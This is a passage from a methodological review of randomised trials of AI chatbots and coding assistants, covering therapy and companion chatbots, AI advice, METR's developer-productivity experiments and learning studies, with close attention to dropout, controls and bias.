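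At 10% overall dropout, the Clearinghouse's optimistic limit on the difference in dropout between groups is a generous 10.9 percentage points, and the limit is lower when more people leave. A 34-point difference might mean that 10% left one group and 44% left the other. Worst-case bounds on the effect for a yes-or-no outcome would then be 54 points wide, and they can never be narrower than 34 points when dropout differs by that much. No plausible effect of a chatbot would be large enough to detect with bounds that wide.

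The warning does not affect the rest of the analysis. The table of bias ratings gives the XiaoE trial a low risk of bias from missing outcomes and the Hong Kong trial only "some concerns". The passage that flags the two trials refers to 12 studies, not 14, so it may come from an earlier draft and may have missed other trials with uneven dropout. The sensitivity analyses vary the statistical model, but none recalculates the average without the flagged trials.

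## Trials against another chatbot or activity

Some trials give the control group another chatbot or activity instead of a waiting list. A few also include a group that gets no chatbot or activity.

### A therapy chatbot, ChatGPT and surveys only

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) compared three groups of adults over three weeks. The researchers asked one group to complete nine sessions with ChatMind, an app whose chatbot helps people define a problem and choose a small step towards solving it, and another to have nine conversations of at least ten minutes with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. They told the control group to answer the surveys and not to use any chatbot for psychological help.

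Everyone got access to ChatMind after the three weeks as their only reward for taking part, so the surveys-only group was in effect on a waiting list. The comparison with ChatGPT controls for more, because both groups talked to a fluent chatbot about their problems on the same schedule. The difference between those two groups reflects ChatMind's therapeutic structure, plus any disappointment people felt at getting ChatGPT when they had signed up for ChatMind.

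| | ChatMind | ChatGPT | Surveys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the first assessment | 44 people | 60 people | 43 people |
| Completed all nine sessions | 39% | 62% | – |
| Extra fall in depression score compared with surveys only (95% confidence interval) | 2.67 points (0.60 to 4.74) | 2.47 points (0.34 to 4.61) | – |
| Answered the final survey, according to the text of the results | 64% | 60% | 65% |
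| Dropped out, according to the table of participants | 66% | 47% | 44% |

Both chatbots reduced depression scores (on a scale from 0 to 27) more than surveys alone did. ChatMind did 0.19 points better than ChatGPT, but the confidence interval runs from 2.59 points better to 2.20 points worse. Either end of that interval is nearly as large as the gain over surveys, so the trial was too small to show that the two chatbots are equally good.

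The gain over surveys is also fragile. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. ChatMind's depression result is significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.046), but only because the tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only evidence in the expected direction. With two-tailed tests and the same correction, p would be about 0.09.

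Dropout makes the result even harder to interpret, because the published figures conflict. The researchers report randomising 185 people in the abstract, but in the methods section they describe randomising 147 people who had completed the first assessment. If they split 185 people equally, each group had about 62, and about 18 people are missing from each of the ChatMind and surveys-only groups before the trial began, but only two from the ChatGPT group. If they randomised 147, group sizes as unequal as 44, 60 and 43 would occur by chance in about one trial in six.

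The table gives two sets of figures for later dropout, and they can't both be right. The researchers' test for unequal dropout (p = 0.08) matches the higher figures. On the lower figures, dropout differs by under 2 points between the ChatMind and surveys-only groups, and the comparison meets the What Works Clearinghouse's cautious limits. On the higher figures, the gap is 22 points and more than half of the participants are missing, so the comparison fails even the optimistic limits. If the missing ChatMind users did no better than the control group, the true gain is about 1.7 points on the lower dropout figures and 0.9 on the higher.

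Kuta analysed all 147 people with a model that assumes the data are missing at random, and describes the result as unbiased. But people who started with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to answer the final survey, and the model did not include that attitude. If these people also gain more from chatbots, the estimates for both chatbots are too high.

The figures for completed sessions are not comparable between the chatbots. The trial tracked whether ChatMind users started at least three sessions a week, but relied on ChatGPT users to confirm each week that they had done their conversations. The first author had worked for the company that owns ChatMind, although researchers outside the company analysed the data. This pilot trial offers weak evidence that three weeks of talking to a chatbot reduces depression scores more than waiting, and no evidence that a purpose-built therapy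 chatbot reduces them more than ChatGPT does.

### Advice or a chat about hobbies

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, ran a much larger trial with far less dropout. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomised 2,302 British adults to nine groups. Everyone talked to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and differed in whether the researchers had told the model to stress safety, to give concrete advice and to use the participant's personal information. The ninth group, about 250 people, talked about a hobby or interest.

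Two to three weeks later, 2,190 people (95%) answered a second survey, with no sign that dropout differed between the groups. The researchers had raised pay from £12 to £18 an hour for this survey, which probably helped. Of the people who had asked for personal advice, 75.6% said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. If each group lost 5% of its members, worst-case bounds on this 16-point gap run from about 10 to 20 points, so missing answers can't explain it.

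The 59.5% matters more for interpreting the result. The hobby chatbot gave about 0.4 pieces of advice per exchange, although the researchers had not told it to give any. Some people in the hobby group probably did buy the book or try the recipe that the model suggested. Others may have said yes because they thought the researchers expected it, or because they counted something they would have done anyway. Such answers are presumably as common among people who discussed their health or career.

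An extreme case shows how much this could matter. If 59.5% of people in every group would say they had followed the advice whatever they had done, and everyone else answers accurately, then the extra 16.1 points in the advice group come from the other 40.5%. The share who really followed the advice is then about 40% (16.1 ÷ 40.5). If everyone answered accurately, the share is 75.6%. The truth is probably in between, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember or give socially desirable answers. It would be better to ask everyone, including people who had no conversation, whether they had done specific things, such as booking a medical appointment or applying for a job.

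The self-reports of benefit have the same weakness. In both the chatbot and hobby groups, people who said they had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt higher than people who had not, by about one point on a five-point scale. Their well-being scores on the questionnaires also improved more. Either acting on almost any suggestion is good for people, or people who report following advice also tend to report feeling better. The trial didn't randomise people to follow advice, so it can't separate these explanations.

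The comparison between the groups as assigned is more reliable for well-being. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. By the second survey, the difference was −0.02 on a combined well-being score, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04, and well-being in both groups had returned to roughly its starting level.

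The paper's title states that AI advice does not improve well-being, but everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so a difference of zero means only that advice and a chat about hobbies had the same effect. Both could have helped equally, done equal harm or done nothing. Well-being returned to its starting level, but this doesn't show which of these happened, because it might have fallen over those weeks without any conversation. Most plausibly, neither had much lasting effect, since a single 20-minute talk is unlikely to change the lives of people who mostly had ordinary problems. But this is a judgement based on general knowledge, and a group that only answered the surveys would have tested it. Such a group would also have shown whether the 6–8% of people whose depression or anxiety scores got noticeably worse was more than normal fluctuation.

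The trial provides clearer evidence about differences between the eight kinds of advice conversation. People whose chatbot had their personal information were more likely to report following its advice (77.7% against 73.6%). They also had slightly better well-being at the second survey, but still did no better than the people who had talked about hobbies.

### A companion chatbot or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle and the New York Times Mini Crossword. Both activities were new daily habits that people did alone by typing, and both groups had the same surveys, interviews and pay. The games involved no conversation, so the comparison separates the effect of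 talking to something that answers like a person from the effects of routine, attention and repeated questions.

After three weeks, Guingrich and Graziano found no significant difference between the chatbot and word-game groups in loneliness, social health or how people rated the effect on their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale in the first week), but not at the end. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a rise associated with the chatbot, but word games could also have reduced the wish for company by keeping people busy. Without an untreated group, we can't tell which group changed.

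The analysis included only the 155 people who completed the study, 78 with the chatbot and 77 with the games. Based on the published percentages, 12 of 90 people left the chatbot group and 16 of 93 left the games group. The 4-point gap in dropout is within the Clearinghouse's cautious limits, but worst-case bounds on the effect for a yes-or-no outcome would still be about 30 points wide.

The researchers had announced the analysis of completers in advance, which prevented them from choosing the most flattering analysis afterwards but doesn't make the completers representative of everyone assigned. The study rules also turned non-use into dropout, because participants were told that they might lose their place if they did the daily task on fewer than four days in a week. They earned a bonus of $5 to $10 a week for doing it on five days or more, and the completers averaged 6.6 days a week.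 The result therefore applies to people who chat with Replika almost every day when they are paid to. Like any per-protocol analysis, it leaves out those who tried the chatbot and disliked it, such as people who quit because it upset them in the first week.

Some of this loss could have been avoided by analyzing everyone in their assigned group, because 16 of the 28 people who left had already answered at least one weekly survey. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could also reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed an effect as large as Mindsurf's, whether a benefit or a harm.

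Use after the payments ended is more informative. Four weeks later, 40 of the 65 respondents in the games group said they had kept playing, but only 14 of the 65 in the chatbot group said they had kept chatting. Replika was therefore less habit-forming than word games for these participants. The high use during the study is also weak evidence of how much people would have used the chatbot on their own.

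The study's main positive finding is a correlation among chatbot users, not a difference between the randomised groups. Users who thought of Replika as more humanlike also reported that it affected their relationships more (r = 0.52). Among people who played word games, those who thought of the games as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships, though the correlation was weaker (r = 0.33). Thinking of a word game as humanlike seems unlikely to affect someone's relationships, so part of the correlation probably comes from people who give high ratings to everything.

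### A month of ChatGPT without a comparison group

The best-known study of this kind had no group without AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 981 people who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomised them to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

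This design can show whether one way of using ChatGPT affects people differently from another, but not whether using ChatGPT at all made people more or less lonely. On average, participants ended the study slightly less lonely and socialising slightly less with other people, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no control group to compare these changes with. Guingrich and Graziano describe an earlier five-week trial that compared 89 people who used a chatbot every day for emotional and social conversations with 60 who used AI and the internet as they normally would.

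Press coverage of the study focused on a different finding. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier, because people who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness, more dependence on the chatbot and less contact with other people. That comparison is not randomised, because participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes a day.

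Heavy users can end up lonelier than light users even if the chatbot has no effect. Suppose 1,000 people start the month equally lonely. In the second week, 100 of them go through a breakup, become 5 points lonelier and start talking to the chatbot for 15 minutes a day. Another 100 use it just as much because they enjoy it, and the remaining 800 stop after 5 minutes each day. At the end, the heavy users are on average 2.5 points lonelier than the light users. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't remove this difference, because everyone started at the same level.

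Five researchers made this objection in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), a critique of the study. They thought it more likely that distressed people sought out the chatbot than that it harmed them, because participants used it for only 5.32 minutes a day on average and even the heaviest user averaged under 28. They also pointed out that the reported effects were tiny, with coefficients of about 0.05 or less.

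The critics also objected to the researchers' use of the open-ended group as the reference, because people in that group could talk about personal matters too. They thought the non-personal group would have been a better placebo. They noted that socialising declined less in the non-personal group, but that its other outcomes, if anything, looked worse than those of the personal-conversation group. This is a fair reading of a mixed result, which gives little support to the idea that personal conversations are the harmful kind.

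The critics' statistical argument is less convincing. The regression predicted loneliness at the end of the study from loneliness at the start and daily use, and they argued that it should have predicted the change in loneliness instead. They worry that if a man starts with the highest possible score of 32, uses the chatbot a lot and improves to 22, which is still lonelier than most people, the regression would link his heavy use to his high final score. But the regression already accounts for his starting score. If the average score was 18 at both times, the regression, with its published coefficient of 0.877 for starting loneliness, would predict a final score of about 30 for him. He finishes 8 points below that, so he counts as evidence that heavier use reduces loneliness.

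The critics are still right that usage and loneliness could be linked for other reasons. A short questionnaire measures loneliness imprecisely, so adjusting for it removes only part of the initial difference between heavy and light users. Events during the month, like the breakups in the example, cause the same bias whether researchers analyse final scores or changes in scores. Only randomly assigning how much people use the chatbot, say 5 or 20 minutes a day, would solve the problem, and the critics recommend this for future studies. They stress that their objections don't show that the chatbot is safe.

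Fang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their abstract, they described the link with heavier use as a correlation, and MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports that Fang was wary of people concluding that more use necessarily does harm. They were less careful in the discussion, where they wrote that long daily interactions "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes".

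### The same trial in a later paper

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) also reports a four-week study of 981 people talking to ChatGPT in nine conditions. This is the same trial, since the paper refers readers to the 2025 one for the full results, so it isn't independent confirmation. It does add a new outcome and describe who is missing from the analysis.

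The researchers enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 1,911 completed the first survey and 1,394 completed the four weeks. They analysed 981, or 39% of those enrolled. About half of those they excluded had missed too many daily tasks or used the chatbot too little. The analysis therefore leaves out most people who lost interest, as in the Replika trial, but on a much larger scale. If the researchers assigned people to conditions after the first survey, 49% of those assigned are missing, and worst-case bounds on a yes-or-no outcome would be nearly 100 percentage points wide.

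The new outcome is whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. They could pick a chatbot, a human, both or neither.

| Daily conversations | Would choose AI at the start | Would choose AI after four weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 points |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 points |

The share who would choose a human fell by 10.3 points in the personal group and hardly changed in the non-personal group. The non-personal group is an active control because its members used the same chatbot just as regularly, so the comparison suggests that personal conversations in particular shift people's preferences towards AI. Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose AI afterwards. The amount of validation was not randomised,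 because the chatbot's replies depended on what people told it.

The first column of the table shows that, despite random assignment, 31.6% of the personal group already preferred AI at the start, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each group, chance would produce differences this large only about four times in a thousand. The most likely explanation is that people who dislike discussing private matters with a machine dropped out more often when asked to do so every day. Participants may also have learned their topic before answering the first survey. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the initial preference, which deals with this difference but not with any others that the same dropout created.

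The paper also reports two short experiments in which the control was a human. Participants chose whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. People rated the AI above the human only if they had chosen the AI. On an automated rating, the AI was equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference seems to come from what people wanted or expected. A trial that recruits through advertisements for a chatbot will mostly attract people who want one, and its results may not apply to people who would rather talk to a human.

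These experiments also show that a human control is difficult to run. The researchers excluded 11% of people in the AI condition and 23% in the human condition, mainly because partners left, the chat software failed or someone sent too few messages. They also moved people to the AI if no human partner was available within three minutes. They report that including everyone who had a conversation hardly changed the results, so the exclusions for technical trouble or short chats are less likely to have created the difference. That analysis can't account for the people whose partner never turned up.

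### One conversation as the baseline

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran two trials side by side to address the missing comparison group. In one, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered a further survey about a month later.

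Within each trial, the researchers randomised three things: how strongly the model encouraged a relationship with the user, whether people talked about emotional matters or debated UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. They controlled its warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that made the model friendlier and more personal when added to its internal calculations, and colder and more formal when subtracted. Users could not undo this by asking the model to behave differently, as they often can when researchers set its personality with written instructions. Every participant used the same underlying model, so the warm and cold versions differed in almost nothing except warmth.

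Dropout from the daily trial was low, given that it set tasks every day for a month. Of the 2,028 people who joined, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 completed the last session. In the other trial, 86.5% returned for the final survey. The researchers found no difference in dropout between the randomised groups.

After a month, people who had used the warm versions had the same emotional health as people who had used the cold ones, with a difference of 0.00 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.05). This is much stronger evidence of no difference than the comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT, whose interval was −0.46 to 0.39. Warm versions did increase attachment. Their users were sadder when the week's conversations ended, by 6 points on a 0–100 scale, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

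The warm versions' appeal also faded. After one conversation, people rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but after 20 conversations the gap was 4 points. A single-session trial, like the one on personal advice, would have mostly measured the effect of novelty.

People who talked about emotional matters for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations (interval 0.01 to 0.11). That difference alone could mean that the emotional conversations did harm or that the debates did good. To find out which, Kirk and colleagues used the one-conversation trial. Compared with people who had a single conversation, those who debated policy every day ended the month 0.09 standard deviations better off, while those who had emotional conversations were only 0.01 better off, which is no real difference. (The published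 interval for the policy debates, 0.08 to 0.25, doesn't fit the estimate and is probably a misprint.) The researchers therefore suggest that emotional conversations do no direct harm but take up time that people could spend on something more beneficial.

That interpretation depends on a non-randomised comparison. The researchers recruited both groups from the same pool, but only one had agreed to a month of daily tasks. That group also earned money every weekday and answered far more questions. If these differences alone made the daily group improve by 0.09 standard deviations more than the other group, then the policy debates had no effect and the emotional conversations made people worse by 0.08. Self-selection could produce a difference that small, and adjusting for people's health at the start might not remove it. Kirk and colleagues state that the comparison between the two trials is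 not causal.

For people in the one-conversation trial, the month was also closer to ordinary life with chatbots than to life without them. A third of participants in the daily trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, and people in the one-conversation trial presumably had similar habits and could continue them. To measure what daily conversations add to this ordinary use, the researchers could have randomly assigned all 3,534 people to either one conversation or a month of daily ones.

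## Experiments at work and in learning

Trials of mental health assistants rely on people's own accounts of how they feel. Experiments at work and in classrooms can record how long a job took or how many answers were right, and expectation and politeness bias these measures less. Data can still be missing, and at work people may keep whole tasks out of the study because they don't want to do them without AI.

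### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI features, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

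Randomising jobs instead of people has each developer work under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers matter much less. Because the developers defined each job before the coin flip, they could not inflate the results by splitting one job into several when they used AI. They did not have to use AI on the jobs where it was allowed, so the experiment estimates the effect of being allowed to use it, which is an intention-to-treat effect with the job as the unit.

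Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists who read the study design had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts who read it had predicted a 38% cut.

The developers' error was large. If a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, a developer who thought AI had saved 20% of the time would believe the job would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. A survey of these developers would have shown a substantial gain from a tool that was slowing them down, much as people in the sham AI experiments thought that a system that did nothing had helped them.

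Missing data probably had little influence on this result. A few jobs had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so Becker and colleagues filled in the missing review times with the average for the same condition. Other ways of filling them in gave similar results. They also examined 20 features of the setting that might have caused the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed and evidence against six, and the evidence on the other nine was unclear. The main limits are that the study had only 16 developers, who reported their own times and knew their projects unusually well. The interval also only just excludes zero.

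### The second experiment

METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and largely the same design. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a wider range of projects. Together they provided data on more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Pay per hour | Time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 16 | $150 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
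| Second experiment, returning | 10 | $50 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second experiment, new | 47 | $50 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both intervals for the second experiment include zero. A rough calculation puts the change from 19% longer to 18% shorter at a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but changes in who took part and what they worked on could also explain some of it. Six of the original developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted a different mix of tasks. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

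### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR distrusts the study's results mainly because the people and tasks most likely to benefit from AI stayed out of it. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. The pay cut from $150 to $50 probably made this worse. A developer who saves an hour per task with AI loses that hour whenever the coin flip rules out AI, and $50 is enough to compensate fewer people for that loss than $150.

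Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose developers have 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and hold back the 20 that AI helps with most:

| Tasks | Number | Minutes without AI | Minutes with AI | Time saved |
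|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted to the study | 80 | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| Held back | 20 | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20% |

Suppose an AI tool saves developers 60% of their time on 20 tasks and 10% on another 80, all equally long. The average saving is 20%. If developers are unwilling to do the first 20 tasks by hand and keep them out of the study, the study's estimate is 10%. Randomisation makes that estimate valid only for the 80 tasks included. If a better tool saves 60% on more tasks and developers withhold those too, the estimate will stay at 10% while the real saving grows.

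Nobody knows how many tasks the developers held back, so researchers cannot calculate bounds on the effect as they could for missing survey answers.

METR also lost tasks after random assignment. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. This is differential dropout of tasks rather than people, and it can reverse the sign of the estimate. Suppose nine in ten tasks take 100 minutes without AI and the tenth takes 300, for an average of 120. If AI cuts the time for every task by 10%, the average with AI is 108 minutes. But if developers give up on all the long tasks when they can't use AI, the average for the tasks they finish without it is 100 minutes, and AI appears to make work 8% slower.

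METR's analysis should prevent some of this error because it accounts for how long developers expected each task to take. Missing tasks that everyone expected to be long no longer distort the comparison, but tasks that developers abandoned after finding them much harder than expected still do.

Two other problems could bias the result in either direction. Developers who used AI agents often worked on something else while the agent was busy. Someone who runs two agents at once for two hours might record two hours for each task, which makes AI look slower than it is, or only the minutes spent typing instructions, which makes it look faster. The quality of the finished work also differed for some developers, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, and measuring time does not capture this.

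METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain. That seems right for the withheld tasks and the missing developers, who seem to be a minority. It is less certain for the estimates as a whole, because of the problems with time and quality.

### An independent reanalysis

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) re-examined METR's published data to see how much the missing tasks might matter. TFD estimated an average speedup of 6% across all developers. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the rest. For the developer who seemed to benefit most, it was 25%.

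If developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and those resembled the 12% group, the true average saving would be about 7%, so leaving them out would hardly change the estimate. If the withheld tasks were all like the 20-hour task that AI could do in two hours, a saving of 90%, the average would be about 23%. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether the withheld tasks are slightly better suited to AI than the submitted ones or of a completely different kind, which can't be determined from the submitted tasks.

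TFD also makes a rough adjustment, assuming that half of the tasks and developers are missing and that the missing half resembles those with the largest gains in the data. This raises the estimate to 20%. TFD deliberately uses assumptions that favour large gains, including the one-hour threshold, and warns that no such calculation can correct for missing data. The reanalysis gives no margins of error, and the largest of 57 individual estimates is probably partly due to luck.

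### What METR has measured since

METR has since looked for ways to measure the benefit of AI without asking anyone to give it up. These studies avoid the problem of people refusing to work without AI, but they have no randomised comparison, so somebody has to estimate what would have happened without it.

In February 2026, METR (2026) tested whether records of work with AI agents could replace an experiment. A researcher collected 5,305 transcripts of seven METR staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had a language model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time people actually spent gave time-savings factors from about 1.5 to 13. The researcher believes the true gain is substantially lower and calls the result a soft upper bound.

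One reason is that people use AI for things they would otherwise not have done. Suppose a programmer has eight hours of important work. With AI she finishes it in four, and spends the other four building a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. Judging by the transcripts, she did 28 hours of work in eight, or 3.5 times as much. But she would never have spent 20 hours on the dashboard. If it is worth as much to her as two hours of important work, she has gained 25%. Epoch AI, a research group that used a similar method on the code of OpenAI's agent Codex, gives the same warning about code that would have been too expensive to write by hand.

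In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed the value of their work. The workers estimated that AI had multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. Their median estimate for speed was higher, at 3, which fits the dashboard example. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR suspects this is because they remembered how badly the developers in the first experiment had misjudged their own speed, so the answers depend on what people have read about AI as well as on what it does for them.

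In November 2026 METR published a much larger study of how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal data and staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in computing power does not explain this, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. If both estimates are right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

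The study uses Anthropic's own past progress as its control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the interval for the acceleration as about 1.3 to 3. The method assumes that progress would otherwise have continued at the old rate, and the result depends on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. Lorica reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Readers also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study is good evidence that AI now speeds up some research considerably, but it measures the gain much less precisely than a trial could.

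Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported METR's latest measurements of what models can do on their own. METR gives models a large set of tasks and rates each task's difficulty by how long it took people to do it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the original measurements the length of the tasks leading models could complete doubled every four months, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The slowdown in METR's first experiment was therefore measured with tools far weaker than today's.

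A more capable model does not necessarily benefit its users more. Capability gains are largest on tasks whose results a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Someone who mostly writes code to a clear specification may therefore benefit far more than someone who decides what is worth building, and testing the model alone cannot show how much of each kind of work a real job involves.

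### Randomising workers instead of tasks

Researchers can also randomise people, giving each one AI for all their work or none of it. METR is considering this design. It would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would refuse to take part, since they would risk losing AI completely. The results would also be less precise, because an experiment with 57 developers would compare 57 people, who work at very different speeds, instead of 800 tasks.

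An employer can measure the benefit more easily because it can give an assistant to some staff first without asking for volunteers. Alibaba did this in the trial of customer service agents, where having access to the assistant helped much less than using it. Agents could not withhold chats from the study, and the company's systems recorded outcomes whether or not agents liked the tool.

Outcomes are harder to define for software. Becker and colleagues describe earlier field and natural experiments in which AI raised developers' output by 14% to 51%, measured by lines of code or number of changes submitted. AI can increase these counts without making anyone more productive, by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

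People who work together also affect each other's results. For example, a company might give AI to half of its developers, who then finish 10% more changes. Colleagues without AI might have to review the extra changes, and so finish 5% fewer of their own. Comparing the two groups would show a gain of 16% (110/95), but the company's total output would have risen by only 2.5%. Randomising whole teams would avoid much of this error if each team reviews its own work.

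A laboratory experiment that gives everyone the same fixed task avoids both the withheld tasks and the reviewing, but the choice of task determines much of the result. Becker and colleagues cite one such experiment in which AI gave a 56% speedup on writing a very basic web server, a task that many programmers have solved in public and that the models had probably seen in training. Another experiment found a 21% speedup. A company can't infer much from either estimate about work on a million lines of its own code.

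### Practising with AI and then working without it

The outcome of interest in learning is usually what people can do after the assistant is gone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that tested this with 1,222 Americans. In the first, 354 people solved fraction problems. The AI group could ask GPT-5, which already had the answers, for help during the first 12 problems. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more problems alone. The control group never had help.

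The AI group solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for the control group. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Liu and colleagues interpret the higher skip rate as a loss of persistence, because participants' pay did not depend on their answers.

The researchers' exclusions could account for most of this gap. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, they removed everyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed control participants who were bad at fractions, but similar people in the AI group could pass by copying the assistant's answers. The researchers removed 43 of 163 control participants but only 6 of 191 in the AI group.

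The people Liu and colleagues removed had not left the study, but removing them biases the comparison in the same way as differential dropout. If none of them could solve any of the final problems, the success rates among everyone assigned were 54% in the control group and 55% in the AI group, and the gap disappears. If they solved a quarter of the problems, the gap is about 5 points instead of 17. An intention-to-treat analysis of everyone who took the final test would have avoided this bias. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may have inflated the gap, and they designed the second experiment to fix this.

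In that experiment, 667 people first worked on three easy problems without help, and only then learned their group. The researchers excluded people who failed all three or the attention check. The AI was not yet available, so it could not affect who passed, and the filter removed similar shares of the two groups (11.7% with AI and 12.9% without). The control group also got a side panel, which showed worked solutions and disappeared when the assistant did, so both groups lost something on their screens.

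| | Share of final problems solved, AI group | Share solved, control group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, filter applied during practice with AI | 57% | 74% | 17 points |
| Experiment 2, filter applied before AI | 71% | 77% | 6 points |
| Experiment 2, only people with a perfect pretest | 78% | 85% | 7 points |

The gap fell by almost two thirds, which suggests that the filter produced much of the first result. The remaining gap was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but the difference in skipped problems was not (10% versus 7%, p = 0.24). The second experiment therefore supports the claim about performance much better than the claim about persistence.

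The last row of the table is the check that Liu and colleagues ran on whether exclusions still drove the result. They kept only people who had solved all three easy problems, which excluded 207 of 349 people in the AI group and 173 of 318 in the control group, or 59% and 54%. Since nobody had used the AI yet, the difference between these two rates must be mostly chance. It does mean that the control group happened to contain slightly more people who were good at fractions, which could have created part of the 6-point gap. Comparing only people with perfect scores removes that advantage, and the gap stays about the same. (The published numbers who remained, 143 and 140, don't match the exclusions, which leave 142 and 145. Even if the five missing control participants had solved nothing, the control group would still be ahead by about 4 points.)

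The check can't detect people who quit after assignment and were never counted. The AI group was larger than the control group in all three experiments, with 644 people against 578 in total. Assignment by coin flip would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time, so this may be chance. If it isn't, some control participants probably quit when they saw a page of fractions and no help. The remaining control participants would then be better at fractions than the AI group, which would make the harm from AI look larger than it is.

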